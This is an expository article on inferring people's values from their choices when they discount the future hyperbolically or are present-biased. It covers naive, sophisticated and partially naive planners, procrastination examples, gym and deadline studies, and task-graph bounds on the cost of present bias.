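# Inferring values from short-sighted and time-inconsistent people

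## Reading preferences from choices that change with time

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what a person values from their choices. Economists do it with purchases, and a social network does it when it uses someone's past clicks to select the next story to show. In machine learning it is usually called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL uses observed sequences of actions to infer a reward function, which assigns each outcome or step a number for how much the person values it.

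Most methods assume that people plan sensibly and then follow the plan, apart from occasional slips, but people often behave differently. For example, someone may decide in the autumn to start saving in January, then in January decide to wait until spring, despite learning nothing new about their income or needs. Economists call this time inconsistency. It makes it hard to infer values from behaviour, because the plan and the act suggest different values and usually only the act is recorded.

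### Choosing, and inferring from choices

A sequential decision problem is the standard description of a choice that unfolds in steps. It lists the states a person can be in, the actions available in each state, the state that follows each action (or the probability of each possible next state, if chance plays a part), and the reward for each step. A policy gives the probability that the person takes each action in each state.

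*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example about a gym. A person can buy a membership, with a reward of −1, or go home, with a reward of 0. A member can then exercise, which is unpleasant and has a reward of −16, or go home. Exercising leads to benefits with a reward of 30. If later rewards count in full, buying the membership, exercising and enjoying the benefits add up to 13, so the person should buy the membership and exercise.

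Real people do not take the best action every time. Inference therefore usually assumes Boltzmann choice, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(α × its value), where the value includes the rewards that the person expects to follow. At α = 0 the person picks at random, and as α grows the best action takes nearly all of the probability. For two options whose values differ by 1, the better one has a probability of 73% at α = 1 and 95% at α = 3. Cheap mistakes are common under this rule and expensive ones rare. (Skalse and Abate write the parameter as β, a letter that economists use for something quite different, as will appear shortly.)

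A planner model is a rule of this kind, one that turns a reward function into choices. Inference runs it backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(reward function | actions) ∝ P(actions | reward function) × P(reward function)

Suppose a café customer values either tea or coffee by 1 more than the other, both possibilities are equally likely beforehand, and α = 1. The customer orders tea with probability 0.73 if they prefer tea and 0.27 if they prefer coffee. Each order of tea therefore multiplies the odds that they prefer tea by about 2.7, and after three in a row the odds are 20 to 1. The same method works for longer problems but takes more computation.

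This arithmetic does not test the planner model itself. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) point out that the usual approach treats every departure from the best choice as random noise, whereas human departures are often systematic. Random errors tend to cancel over many observations, but a consistent bias does not. If the planner model omits that bias, an observer applying Bayes' rule will count each instance of it as further evidence for the wrong reward function. Evans and his co-authors therefore treat the biases as unknown, and infer the strength of a person's discounting together with the person's utilities.

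### Three ways of discounting the future

Discounting means giving a reward less weight the further away it lies. In the model that became standard in economics, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1937, each extra period of delay shrinks the weight by the same proportion. This is called exponential discounting, and it gives a reward t steps away a weight of γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, attribute the model's success to its simplicity and its similarity to the compound interest formula. No research had shown that people behave this way, and Samuelson called the assumption "completely arbitrary".

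People's answers to a 1981 survey by Richard Thaler did not look like exponential discounting. The median respondent wanted $20 in a month, $50 in a year or $100 in ten years in place of $15 immediately, which implies annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. If reward is measured in dollars, an exponential discounter who wanted $20 after one month would want more than $14 quadrillion after ten years.

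Hyperbolic discounting fits such answers better. A reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and slowly later; a larger k means more impatience. Economists often prefer a simpler approximation, which Laibson (1997) named quasi-hyperbolic in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*. Its weights are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, .... The factor δ plays the same role as γ, and the extra factor β, which is below 1, reduces the weight of every reward that isn't immediate, so the model is also called present bias. When β = 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting.

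The table gives the weight of a reward at several delays. It uses the values of γ, β and δ that Laibson chose for a graph of the curves, with a day as the period, and k is 0.2 per day.

| Days until the reward | Exponential (γ = 0.97) | Hyperbolic (k = 0.2) | Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.6, δ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.970 | 0.833 | 0.594 |
| 5 | 0.859 | 0.500 | 0.571 |
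| 10 | 0.737 | 0.333 | 0.543 |
| 30 | 0.401 | 0.143 | 0.444 |
| 31 | 0.389 | 0.139 | 0.439 |
| 100 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.220 |

With these numbers, the exponential and the hyperbolic discounter are equally impatient overall, in that both place the same low value on a reward 100 days away. They differ in how much value a reward loses when it is delayed by one more day. For the exponential discounter, it always loses 3%. For the hyperbolic discounter, it loses 17% if it would otherwise arrive now, and less than 3% if it would otherwise arrive in a month. For the quasi-hyperbolic discounter, it loses 41% on the first day and 1% on every day after that.

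### The reversal

A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 who is offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow takes the $100, because the later sum is worth only 110/1.2 = $91.7 today. If both offers are pushed back by thirty days, the person plans to wait for the larger sum, because $110 on day 31 is worth 110/7.2 = $15.3 today, while $100 on day 30 is worth 100/7 = $14.3. But on day 30 the choice is again between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, and the person takes the $100.

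The ranking in fact reverses a little earlier, when the smaller reward is five days away. The two sums are then worth 100/2 and 110/2.2, which both equal 50. The person prefers the $110 when the wait is longer than that and the $100 when it is shorter. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter switches later, only when the $100 is available immediately, because β reduces the value of both rewards by the same factor as long as both lie in the future.

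Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue cite experiments that found reversals of this type in people and in pigeons. They also note that these experiments compared near and distant choices at a single time, and that researchers mostly assumed the same subjects would change their minds if asked again thirty days later. It is also disputed whether such answers measure a preference at all.

An exponential discounter never switches. With γ = 0.97 the person waits for the $110 both times, and with γ = 0.90 the person takes the $100 both times, since 110 × 0.90 is 99. Impatience alone therefore does not make a person's choices inconsistent. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads a person to abandon a plan merely because time has passed.

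Let d(t) be the weight on a reward at delay t. The choice between a smaller reward at delay t and a larger one at t + 1 depends on how d(t + 1)/d(t) compares with the ratio of the smaller amount to the larger. If d(t + 1)/d(t) differs between two delays, some pairs of amounts have a ratio between the two values, and for those amounts the preference will flip. In the example, 100/110 = 0.909 falls between the hyperbolic discounter's 0.833 for tomorrow against today and 0.972 for day 31 against day 30. To rule out flips for all amounts, d(t + 1)/d(t) has to be the same at every delay. Since d(0) = 1, that leaves only exponential discounting, d(t) = γ^t. Conversely, an exponential discounter's preferences never flip, because each passing day multiplies the value of every remaining reward by the same factor, 1/γ, which cannot change their order. Strotz put the intuition in terms of years, saying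 that the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 has to be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

The result assumes that the weight on a reward depends on how far away it is, and that the same function applies whatever today's date. Strotz's example is a glass of champagne on September 26. If he gives it extra weight because that is his birthday, the extra weight stays the same as the day approaches and causes no conflict. By contrast, weight that depends on distance changes every day. The function itself can also change over time. Frederick and colleagues observe that someone who discounts exponentially at one rate today and another tomorrow can be inconsistent. Changing a plan in response to news does not count as inconsistency in this sense.

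The gym example carries the reversal over to a plan with several steps. Let k = 1 per step. From the start, exercise is one step away and counts −16/2 = −8, while the benefit is two steps away and counts 30/3 = 10. With the fee of 1 the plan comes to +1, and the person joins. Once the person is a member, exercise counts its full −16 and the benefit only 15. The total is now −1, and the member goes home. (This assumes a naive planner, one who does not see the change coming; a sophisticated planner would foresee it and keep the fee.)

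Under the true rewards, any consistent planner would do better to go straight home than to pay for a membership and not use it. An observer who assumes consistent planning must therefore either treat the behaviour as a mistake or infer different rewards. The simplest change is that exercise isn't worth the effort and owning the membership is pleasant. If the same thing happens every January, a mistake becomes hard to believe, and the observer is more likely to conclude, wrongly, that the person likes owning memberships.

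### Where the models came from

Strotz asked whether a person free to reconsider a plan would keep to it, and concluded that in general the person would not. He suspected that most people start out overvaluing what is near and that upbringing teaches them to plan consistently, but he proposed no formula for the curve. The β and δ weights first appeared in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (Phelps and Pollak, 1968), where they described how much one generation cares about the consumption of its successors. Meanwhile, experimenters were finding steep-then-shallow curves in animals. The psychologist George Ainslie let pigeons choose between pecking a key for a little food at once and holding off for more food later. He reported in *Impulse control in pigeons* (1974) that most of them pecked on over 95% of trials. However, three of the ten consistently pecked another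 key beforehand when doing so removed the temptation, but not when it had no such effect. Making a choice now that removes or penalises a later option is called commitment. In *Specious Reward* (1975), Ainslie built a theory of impulsiveness on discounting and credited Strotz with noticing that people's preferences change without new information. Jon Elster applied the Phelps and Pollak weights to a single person in 1979, and in 1997 Laibson used them to explain why people might want to lock savings away in houses and pensions. Economists have used the β and δ form widely ever since.

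### The smoker who wants to quit

One of Strotz's examples of the steep early curve was a person who decides to quit smoking after the weekend. Evans and colleagues use a similar case to illustrate a problem for inference. Someone smokes every day, wishes to quit, and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still fail to identify what the person values.

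*Now or Later?* (Crawford, 2014) gives the example of exercise that takes effort worth 6 today and brings benefits worth 8 later, for a person with β = 1/2 and δ = 1. The same figures can describe a day without cigarettes, with 6 in craving that day and 8 in later health. Going without today is worth −6 + 8/2 = −2, so the person smokes. Going without tomorrow is worth (−6 + 8)/2 = +1, so the person plans to stop tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, going without is again worth −2, so the person smokes again.

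An observer whose planner model has no present bias (β = 1) can explain the smoking by supposing that the later health is worth 4 to the person instead of 8. Going without today then comes to −6 + 4 = −2, the same as before. Under Boltzmann choice, the two accounts give the same probability of smoking every day, whatever the value of α, and that probability is close to 1 when α is large. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the odds between them unchanged, however many days the observer records. But the accounts disagree about the person's values, because the later health outweighs the discomfort of the craving only in the account with present bias.

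A choice made in advance would tell the two smokers apart. Suppose a clinic offers a binding place for one smoke-free day next month. The present-biased smoker values it at (−6 + 8)/2 = +1 and tends to accept. The smoker who cares less about health values it at −6 + 4 = −2 and tends to refuse. A record of daily smoking contains no such advance choices.

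## Naive, sophisticated and partially naive planners

A discount function alone does not determine what a person will do, because the value of an action today often depends on what they do later. For example, a gym membership is worth buying only for someone who will use it. An exponential discounter can safely assume that they will follow today's plan tomorrow. For anyone else, a planner model also needs an assumption about how the person expects to choose later.

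Economists usually model a time-inconsistent person as a series of selves, one for each period. Each self chooses only its own period's action, based on its preferences and its beliefs about what later selves will do. Strotz and, after him, Robert Pollak described two extreme beliefs. A naive person expects later selves to want what the present self wants, while a sophisticated person knows exactly what later selves will want and plans accordingly.

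### Three planners at the gym

Skalse and Abate define these two beliefs for any discount function and add a resolute planner, who sticks to the first plan even if their preferences change.

The resolute planner picks the plan with the highest value at the start and keeps to it, still measuring every delay from the start. The naive planner picks the plan that looks best at each step and takes that plan's first action, without checking whether it will follow the rest. The sophisticated planner takes the action that is best given what it will actually do afterwards. One finds a sophisticated policy by solving the last decision first and working backwards.

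The three planners act differently in the gym example, although they have the same rewards and weights (1, 1/2 and 1/3 at successive steps).

| Planner | Value of joining, seen from the start | Value of exercising, once a member | Behaviour | Sum of rewards, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | −1 − 8 + 10 = +1 | −8 + 10 = +2 | Joins and exercises | 13 |
| Naive | −1 − 8 + 10 = +1 | −16 + 15 = −1 | Joins, then goes home | −1 |
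| Sophisticated | −1 | −16 + 15 = −1 | Goes home without joining | 0 |

The resolute planner still gives the exercise a weight of 1/2 when the time for it comes, and so goes through with it. The sophisticated planner looks at the member's decision first and sees that a member will go home. Joining therefore means paying 1 for nothing. (To an observer, this planner looks just like someone with no interest in fitness.)

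Skalse and Abate prove that the three definitions coincide under exponential discounting, where each amounts to ordinary optimal planning. This is why most work on inference could ignore the distinction.

Under other kinds of discounting, a resolute planner's choice can depend on when they made the plan. Suppose a person can take a reward of 2 now or a reward of 3 one step later, with the same weights as before. Someone who makes the plan on the spot compares 2 with 3/2 and takes the 2. Someone who made the plan two steps earlier compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits for the 3. An observer therefore has to know when the plan began to predict a resolute planner's choice, but not to predict the choice of a naive or sophisticated planner, which depends only on the current situation.

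To allow for mistakes, Skalse and Abate apply Boltzmann choice to each planner's values. With α = 1, the naive planner joins the gym with probability 73% and the sophisticated one with probability 27%. Once they are members, both exercise with probability 27%. This sophisticated planner foresees the change in its preferences but not its random mistakes, because its value of −1 for joining assumes that a member will certainly go home.

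### When foresight helps and when it hurts

In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin showed that sophistication can worsen the effects of present bias as well as reduce them. They consider a person with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 who has to do something exactly once within a fixed number of periods. In each period the person does it or waits, and cannot bind later selves.

"Doing It Now or Later" (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) first considers a person who must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better every week, so the loss from missing one rises from 3 to 5, 8 and 13. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whichever Saturday the person chooses, so it doesn't affect the choice. A person without present bias (β = 1) writes the report on the first Saturday.

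The naive person compares a loss of 3 today with a loss of 5 next week, which counts as 5/2 = 2.5, and goes to the cinema. A week later the choice is 5 against 8/2 = 4, and a week after that it is 8 against 13/2 = 6.5. The person waits each time, expecting to write the report the following Saturday, and ends up missing the best film.

The sophisticated person reasons backwards. On the third Saturday they would wait, because 6.5 is less than 8. Waiting on the second Saturday would therefore mean writing the report on the fourth, which counts as 6.5, so they would write it on the second, which counts as 5. On the first Saturday they expect this and wait, because writing the report a week later counts as only 2.5, against 3 for writing it now. They finish one week late, with an undiscounted loss of 5.

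The second example uses the same films, but the person has a coupon for only one of them. The numbers 3, 5, 8 and 13 are now immediate rewards. A person without present bias waits for the last film. The naive person plans to do the same, and waits through the first two weeks because 13/2 = 6.5 is more than 3 or 5. In the third week they see the film, because 8 is more than 6.5.

The sophisticated person foresees giving in during the third week and watching the film worth 8. In the second week, that film counts as only 4, so they would watch the one worth 5. In the first week, the film worth 5 counts as only 2.5, so they watch the one worth 3. Someone who knows that they will give in later has less reason to hold out now. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare this to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players who expect betrayal in the last round betray each other in every earlier round.

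| Planner | Report: Saturday chosen (cost) | Coupon: Saturday chosen (reward) |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | First (3) | Fourth (13) |
| Naive | Fourth (13) | Third (8) |
| Sophisticated | Second (5) | First (3) |

In both examples the sophisticated person acts before the naive one. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in this setting the sophisticated person never acts later. The naive person acts today only if that is better than acting in any later period. For the sophisticated person, acting today only has to be better than acting in the one later period when they would actually act if they waited. So whenever the naive person would act, the sophisticated person would too.

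Foresight can even lead someone with present bias to do unpleasant work too early. Suppose a paper is worth 12 if written on Friday and 18 if written on Saturday or Sunday, and the sport that the writer misses is worth 3, 8 and 13 on the three days. Saturday is best, with a net value of 10, against 9 on Friday and 5 on Sunday. But the writer gives future costs and benefits, including the value of the paper, half weight. A sophisticated writer knows on Friday that they would put the paper off on Saturday, because writing it then would be worth 18/2 − 8 = 1, while waiting until Sunday would be worth (18 − 13)/2 = 2.5. They therefore compare Sunday, worth 2.5, with writing immediately, worth 12/2 − 3 = 3, and write the paper on Friday. An observer who didn't know that the writer expected to procrastinate on Saturday would see someone unusually keen to finish.

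The damage can be large even when the bias is small. Let β = 0.9, and let the cost of a task start at 10 and rise by 10% in each of 25 periods. Waiting one period always looks slightly better, since the next period's cost is weighted at 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of the current one. The naive person waits until the end and incurs a cost of 98, while the sophisticated person acts in the first period at a cost of 10. If the same numbers are immediate rewards, the naive person waits until the second-to-last period and gets 90, while the sophisticated person takes the 10 at the start. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that a small present bias can do severe harm only to naive people when costs are immediate, and only to sophisticated people when rewards are immediate.

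Naive and sophisticated planners sometimes spend identically, so an observer can't tell them apart by their spending even though their plans differ. Suppose a person has 120 to spend over three periods with no interest, δ = 1 and β = 1/2, and the utility of spending c is log c. A naive person spends 60 now and plans to spend 30 in each later period, but when the second period arrives, they spend 40 and leave 20. A sophisticated person also spends 60 now, but expects from the start to spend 40 and then 20. Foreseeing this doesn't change how much they spend now because, with logarithmic utility, the proportions in which the remainder is divided later only add a constant to today's calculation.

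Pollak proved in 1968 that naive and sophisticated people with logarithmic utility save the same share of their wealth, whatever their discount function. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who saves more, the naive or the sophisticated agent?*, extend the result to a family of utility functions with a parameter θ, which measures how strongly a person resists shifting consumption between periods and equals 1 for logarithmic utility. For any discount function, the sophisticated person saves a larger share when θ is above 1 and a smaller share when it is below 1. This rule no longer holds once the model includes risky wages or limits on borrowing. Making people more aware of their bias could therefore raise or lower their saving, depending on θ, which is unrelated to the bias.

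### Partial naivety

Most people probably lie between the extremes. They know they will be tempted next week but underestimate how much. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, describe this with a second number, β̂, which is the present bias a person expects to have in all later periods. The person's actual present bias is β. A sophisticated person has β̂ = β, a fully naive person has β̂ = 1, and a partially naive person has a β̂ between β and 1.

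Predicting what a partially naive person will do takes two steps. The first is to work out how a sophisticated person with present bias β̂ would act from the next period onwards, which is how the partially naive person expects to act. The second is to find the best action today under the true β, given that forecast. The model assumes the person is certain of β̂, although O'Donoghue and Rabin doubt that a less confident forecast would change much.

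In his lectures *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, Sarver (2024) solves the report example for every possible β̂, keeping the true β at 0.5.

| Believed β̂ | Saturday on which the person writes the report | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.615 | Second | 5 |
| 0.615 to 0.625 | First | 3 |
| 0.625 to 1 | Fourth | 13 |

A person with a β̂ of 0.65 knows about most of their bias but behaves exactly like someone who knows nothing of it. A person with a β̂ in the narrow middle band wrongly believes that, if they wait, they will write the report on the third Saturday. That prospect counts as 8/2 = 4, which is worse than the 3 for writing it now. Because of this mistaken belief, they write it at once and do better than the sophisticated person.

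A much smaller error can cause endless delay when the task has no deadline. For example, a person with a β of 0.85 and a β̂ of 0.86 might face a chore that takes 60 units of effort on the day they do it and brings 10 units of benefit on every day after that. δ is close enough to 1 to ignore.

Putting the chore off until tomorrow reduces the weight of the effort from 60 to 51, a saving of 9, but loses one day's benefit, which counts as 8.5. The person would therefore rather do it tomorrow than today. A two-day delay would lose 17, more than the saving, so waiting makes sense only if they will really do the chore tomorrow. They believe they will, because they expect their present bias tomorrow to be 0.86, and a further delay would then save 8.4 and lose 8.6. But their present bias tomorrow is actually 0.85 again, so a further delay saves 9 and loses 8.5, and they keep putting the chore off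 every day for the same reason.

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that for anyone even slightly naive, with β̂ at all above β, there is some worthwhile task that the person will put off for ever. Sarver proves the converse for tasks with a deadline: for any one task, a belief close enough to the truth leads to the same behaviour as full sophistication. In the chore example the dividing line is a β̂ of about 0.857. How much naivety is harmless therefore depends on the task. O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge that literally endless delay is an artefact of the simple model, because deadlines and other pressures usually end it.

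Adding a better option can also make things worse. Suppose there is a lesser version of the chore, which takes 30 units of effort and brings 9 units of benefit a day. On its own, the person does it immediately, because waiting saves only 4.5 and forfeits 7.65. If both versions are available, the person prefers the better one, since its extra benefit of 1 a day eventually outweighs the extra effort, but then puts it off day after day and never does either. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that employees may behave like this with pension plans: they would sign up at once if there were a single investment option, but with several they keep planning to find the best one soon. An observer would see the person choose the lesser version over nothing, then choose nothing when the better version is added, and no fixed ranking of the three outcomes can produce both choices.

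### Why sophisticated policies need not be unique

A sophisticated person can be hard to predict, even though they have no mistaken beliefs about their own future choices. Their best action today depends on what they will do tomorrow, which depends on what they will do the day after, and so on. If there is no last day, there is no point from which to start working backward.

A sophisticated person with β = 0.85 who faces the original chore will put up with a delay of one day but not two. They wait if they expect to do the chore tomorrow, but do it now if they expect to put it off until the day after. They could therefore plan to do it on the first odd-numbered day or on the first even-numbered day. Either policy is consistent, because someone who expects to follow it in the future prefers to follow it today. O'Donoghue and Rabin find three such policies for a person who would tolerate a two-day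 delay.

They must also assume that the person does not switch between policies. Someone who believed on even days that they would follow the odd-day policy, and on odd days that they would follow the even-day policy, would always expect to act tomorrow and so would never act, despite knowing their own bias perfectly.

If the person has to do the chore by a known last day, the ambiguity disappears, because working backwards from that day gives one answer. But whether they act on the first day or the second then depends on whether the number of days is odd or even, which Sarver finds a bit strange and potentially unrealistic. He notes that in a later model by Carroll and colleagues, which adds uncertainty, the person acts according to a fixed threshold instead.

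Ties are the other cause, and they can arise even in a problem with a fixed end. In an example by Skalse and Abate, a person can take a reward of 1/2 immediately or go on. One step later, anyone who went on chooses between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2 after another step. If rewards zero, one and two steps away have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the later self values both options at 1 and is indifferent. The earlier self prefers the 2, because from the start the 1 is worth 1/2 and the 2 is worth 2/3. Stopping is therefore reasonable if the later self will take the 1, since going on is then worth no more than the immediate reward, but going on is strictly better if the later self will wait for the 2.

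Both policies are sophisticated, but a half-and-half mixture of them is not. If the later self is equally likely to follow either policy, going on is worth 7/12, so the person should never take the 1/2. As a result, no single list of action values describes every sophisticated policy, although such a list always exists for naive and resolute planners. Inference needs one prediction for each reward function, so Skalse and Abate assume that the sophisticated planner breaks every tie evenly. They adopt this rule for convenience, not because people have been observed to follow it.

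### How well people foresee their own choices

Economists have tended to assume that people are sophisticated, because they usually assume that people predict the future correctly. In their 1999 paper, O'Donoghue and Rabin argue from everyday behaviour that people are partly sophisticated and partly naive. Some people pay for alcohol clinics or for savings clubs that lock money away until Christmas, which a fully naive person would see no point in doing. Yet people also give in to a food or a cigarette today while repeatedly predicting that they will resist tomorrow.

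Gym contracts provide better evidence. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier tracked health club members' attendance over time. In Crawford's summary of their results, members paid an average of $75 a month and came four times, or about $19 a visit, when they could have paid $10 a visit. A sophisticated person who expected to come so rarely would not have taken the monthly contract. The fully naive planner of the gym example would have joined and never come, so that planner does not fit the results either.

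The natural reading is that members overestimated how often they would come. But a sophisticated person might also willingly pay extra for a monthly contract, because it makes each further visit free and so makes it easier to go. Members' delays in cancelling count against this as a full explanation. The contracts renewed automatically, and members let time pass between their last visit and cancelling. The gap tended to be longer for those who had overpaid more in their first months. Paying for a gym one has stopped visiting does not encourage exercise, and the delay looks a lot like naive procrastination, where people put off a chore because they expect to do it soon.

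None of this gives a figure for β̂, because the choice of contract also depends on β and on how much the person values exercise. To separate them, a researcher needs three answers about the same piece of work. Suppose the pay always comes after the work. A week ahead, someone requires $10 to do an hour of a dull task, but on the day they require $12.50. Then β = 10/12.5 = 0.8, since on the day the effort counts in full and the pay is multiplied by β. If they predicted a week earlier that they would ask for $11 on the day, then β̂ = 10/11, or about 0.91. The prediction is hard to measure because paying people for accurate predictions also gives them a reason to stick to what they predicted, which can hide the error the experiment is meant to find.

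Deadlines are a rougher test of whether people foresee their own self-control problems. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch studied 99 professionals taking a course at MIT that required three short papers, with a penalty of 1% of the grade for each day late. One section had evenly spaced deadlines. In the other, students chose their own, and a student with no self-control problem had no reason to set any before the end of term. According to Crawford, 37 of the 51 students set earlier ones, on average 42, 26 and 10 days before the end. Their grades averaged 86, against 89 in the section with fixed deadlines. The students evidently foresaw some difficulty, but Crawford interprets the lower grades as a sign that they underestimated it. The two sections may have differed in other ways, but a proofreading task had similar results. People did best with evenly spaced deadlines, less well with deadlines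 they set themselves, and worst with a single deadline at the end.

### Learning about one's own self-control

A person who has planned to start tomorrow a hundred times has plenty of evidence about their own β, so β̂ might be expected to fall towards β with experience. *Choice and Procrastination* assumes that it does not. O'Donoghue and Rabin think some learning is likely, but they suspect that it is slow and that people do not apply what they learn in one situation to another. For example, someone may know that they never do their tax return early and still be confident about a new diet.

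Theory alone does not settle whether people learn about their own self-control. S. Nageeb Ali showed in 2011 that people with time-inconsistent preferences will learn the full truth about their self-control if they can use a flexible form of commitment and their beliefs update automatically with what they observe. *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control* (Christensen and Murooka, 2019) drops both conditions. In its model, a person cannot commit to any later action and starts out unsure whether their later selves will be consistent. Their beliefs do not update automatically, but they can find out for certain by spending one period thinking about it, during which they can do nothing else.

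A consistent person always takes this opportunity to learn when the knowledge would be useful, but an inconsistent person may put it off for ever, even if it takes only time. Finding out would change what they do later, bringing forward effort as well as benefits. They also think they are probably consistent, so they expect to do both the thinking and the task soon anyway. Christensen and Murooka give the example of a school leaver. If she knew she was inconsistent, she would start an apprenticeship now, since the early effort of a degree would be too much for her. But she believes she will probably be more patient next year, so she plans to go to university then, and she may end up doing neither.

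The result requires later selves who disagree with one another, as they do under hyperbolic discounting. With the β and δ weights, the present self disagrees with all the later ones but sees no conflict among them, so the person does not put off free learning. A person who could commit to later actions would not put it off either. The result also assumes that people must set aside time to learn from their own past, which is questionable because some failures are hard to overlook. Christensen and Murooka explain how naivety could survive repeated experience, but they have no data on how often it does.

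The speed of learning matters for inference because a record of someone's choices may cover years. In the chore example, a person whose β̂ falls from 0.86 to 0.85 goes from never doing the chore to doing it within two days, even though neither the rewards nor the true β has changed. An observer who assumes a fixed β̂ would have to attribute the difference to a change in what the person wants.

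## Procrastination and abandonment as paths through a graph of tasks

The Saturday report, the film coupon and the endless chore each needed a separate model. Kleinberg and Oren's *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014) describes such situations with one model, the task graph. Its points are the stages of a task, and its links are the steps between them, each with a cost. The links only run forwards, from a start to a goal. Whatever a person does is a path through the graph, so we can prove results about every task of this kind at once.

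The person in the basic model is a naive planner with present bias β and δ = 1. At each point they look for the path to the goal with the lowest total cost, counting the next step's cost in full and multiplying the cost of every later step by β. They take the first step of that path, then repeat the calculation from the new point.

Kleinberg and Oren's first example has three paths and a person with β = 1/2.

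| Path | Cost of each step | True total | Total as it looks from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 16 + 1 + 1 = 18 |
| B | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 8 + 4 + 4 = 16 |
| C | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 8 + 1 + 8 = 17 |

The person sets out on B, which shares its first step with C. After that step, the rest of B looks like 8 + 4 = 12 and the rest of C like 2 + 8 = 10, so they switch to C. Its actual total is 26, the highest of the three paths.

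### Procrastination, abandonment and deadlines

In 1991 the economist George Akerlof described how he had put off sending a parcel for months. Sending it took a good deal of effort, and each day of delay caused a small loss because nobody could use the contents. Suppose sending it takes 10 units of effort, a day's delay is as bad as 1 unit and β = 1/2. Sending the parcel today takes 10 units, while sending it tomorrow looks like 1 + 10/2 = 6. Akerlof therefore waits, and faces the same comparison the next day. If he can put it off for at most 30 days, the total comes to 30 + 10 = 40, compared with 10 if he had sent it on the first day. In general, he waits whenever the loss from a day's delay is less than (1 − β) times the effort.

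Kleinberg and Oren model giving up by placing a reward at the goal. The reward counts at β times its value until the person has it, and the person quits if even the easiest remaining path seems to take more effort than the discounted reward is worth. Suppose a project has two steps, requiring 1 and then 4 units of effort, and a reward worth 7 units. With β = 1/2, the reward counts as 3.5. At the start, the second step is also halved, so the total effort seems to be 1 + 4/2 = 3 and the person begins. After the first step, the second counts in full, and the person quits because 4 is more than 3.5.

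In a longer example, a student takes a three-week course with two projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one and 9 with both. Passing is worth 16, but the student halves future effort and rewards, so it counts as 8 beforehand. In the first week, the student does nothing and plans to do one project in each of the other weeks, because that seems to take 1 + 8/2 = 5 units, while starting now seems to take 4 + 5/2 = 6.5. In the second week, leaving both projects until the end seems to take 1 + 9/2 = 5.5, while doing one now seems to take 4 + 4/2 = 6, so the student waits again. In the last week, the two projects take 9 units, which is more than 8, so the student drops out.

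The instructor can prevent this by requiring one project by the end of the second week. The deadline deletes the point in the graph where two weeks have passed and no project is finished. The student now does one project in the second week and one in the third, and passes. Deleting an option can never help a consistent planner, who would not have chosen a bad option anyway. An observer who didn't know about present bias would see the student drop out of the course without the deadline but finish the course with it, and might conclude that the student valued the second version more.

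### How much present bias can cost

In the parcel example the loss grows in proportion to the number of days, but it grows much faster if waiting takes no effort and the task gets harder. O'Donoghue and Rabin's task was a mild case, with the effort required rising by 10% a period. With β = 1/2, a person keeps waiting even if the effort rises by a factor of 1.9 a day, and after ten days a task that would have taken 1 unit of effort takes 613. The ratio between the effort the person spends and the least effort possible can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the graph.

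The ratio cannot grow faster than that, and Kleinberg and Oren explain why in the 2018 version of *Time-Inconsistent Planning*. A person leaves the least-effort path only if the effort of the next step, plus β times the least effort needed to finish from the new point, looks no greater than the effort of staying on the path. The least effort needed from the new point is therefore at most 1/β times the least effort needed from the old one. Since this holds at every step, the person's total effort in a graph with n points is at most (1/β)^(n−2) times the least possible.

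Akerlof's story can be drawn as a graph with a row of days, where each day links to the next day and also straight to the goal. Kleinberg and Oren call this shape a fan. They prove that any graph in which the ratio is exponential in n contains a fan whose size is at least a fixed fraction of n. The fan may appear only after one ignores the direction of the links, deletes parts of the graph and merges connected groups of points into single points.

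The proof starts from the fact that a person can only incur an enormous total cost if at some stage they are enormously far from the goal, where distance is the cost of the lowest-cost remaining path. On the part of their path leading up to that stage, the distance grows by at most a factor of 1/β per step, so it passes through every level on the way up, from 1/β times the original distance to (1/β)² times and so on. For each level, let the marked point be the last point on this part of the path where the distance is still within that level. The lowest-cost path from a marked point to the goal never touches this part of the person's path again, because all the later points are further from the goal and the links only run forwards, so it can't return to earlier ones. Every marked point therefore has its own exit to the goal, which the person passed by, and these exits are the spokes of the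 fan.

*Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (Tang, Teng and colleagues, 2014) found the exact limit on the ratio. If a graph contains no fan with k spokes, the ratio is at most (1/β)^(k−2). With β = 1/2 and no fan of five spokes, for example, a person's total cost is at most eight times the minimum. A graph that does contain such a fan can still have a small ratio if the fan's costs are mild, as in the parcel example.

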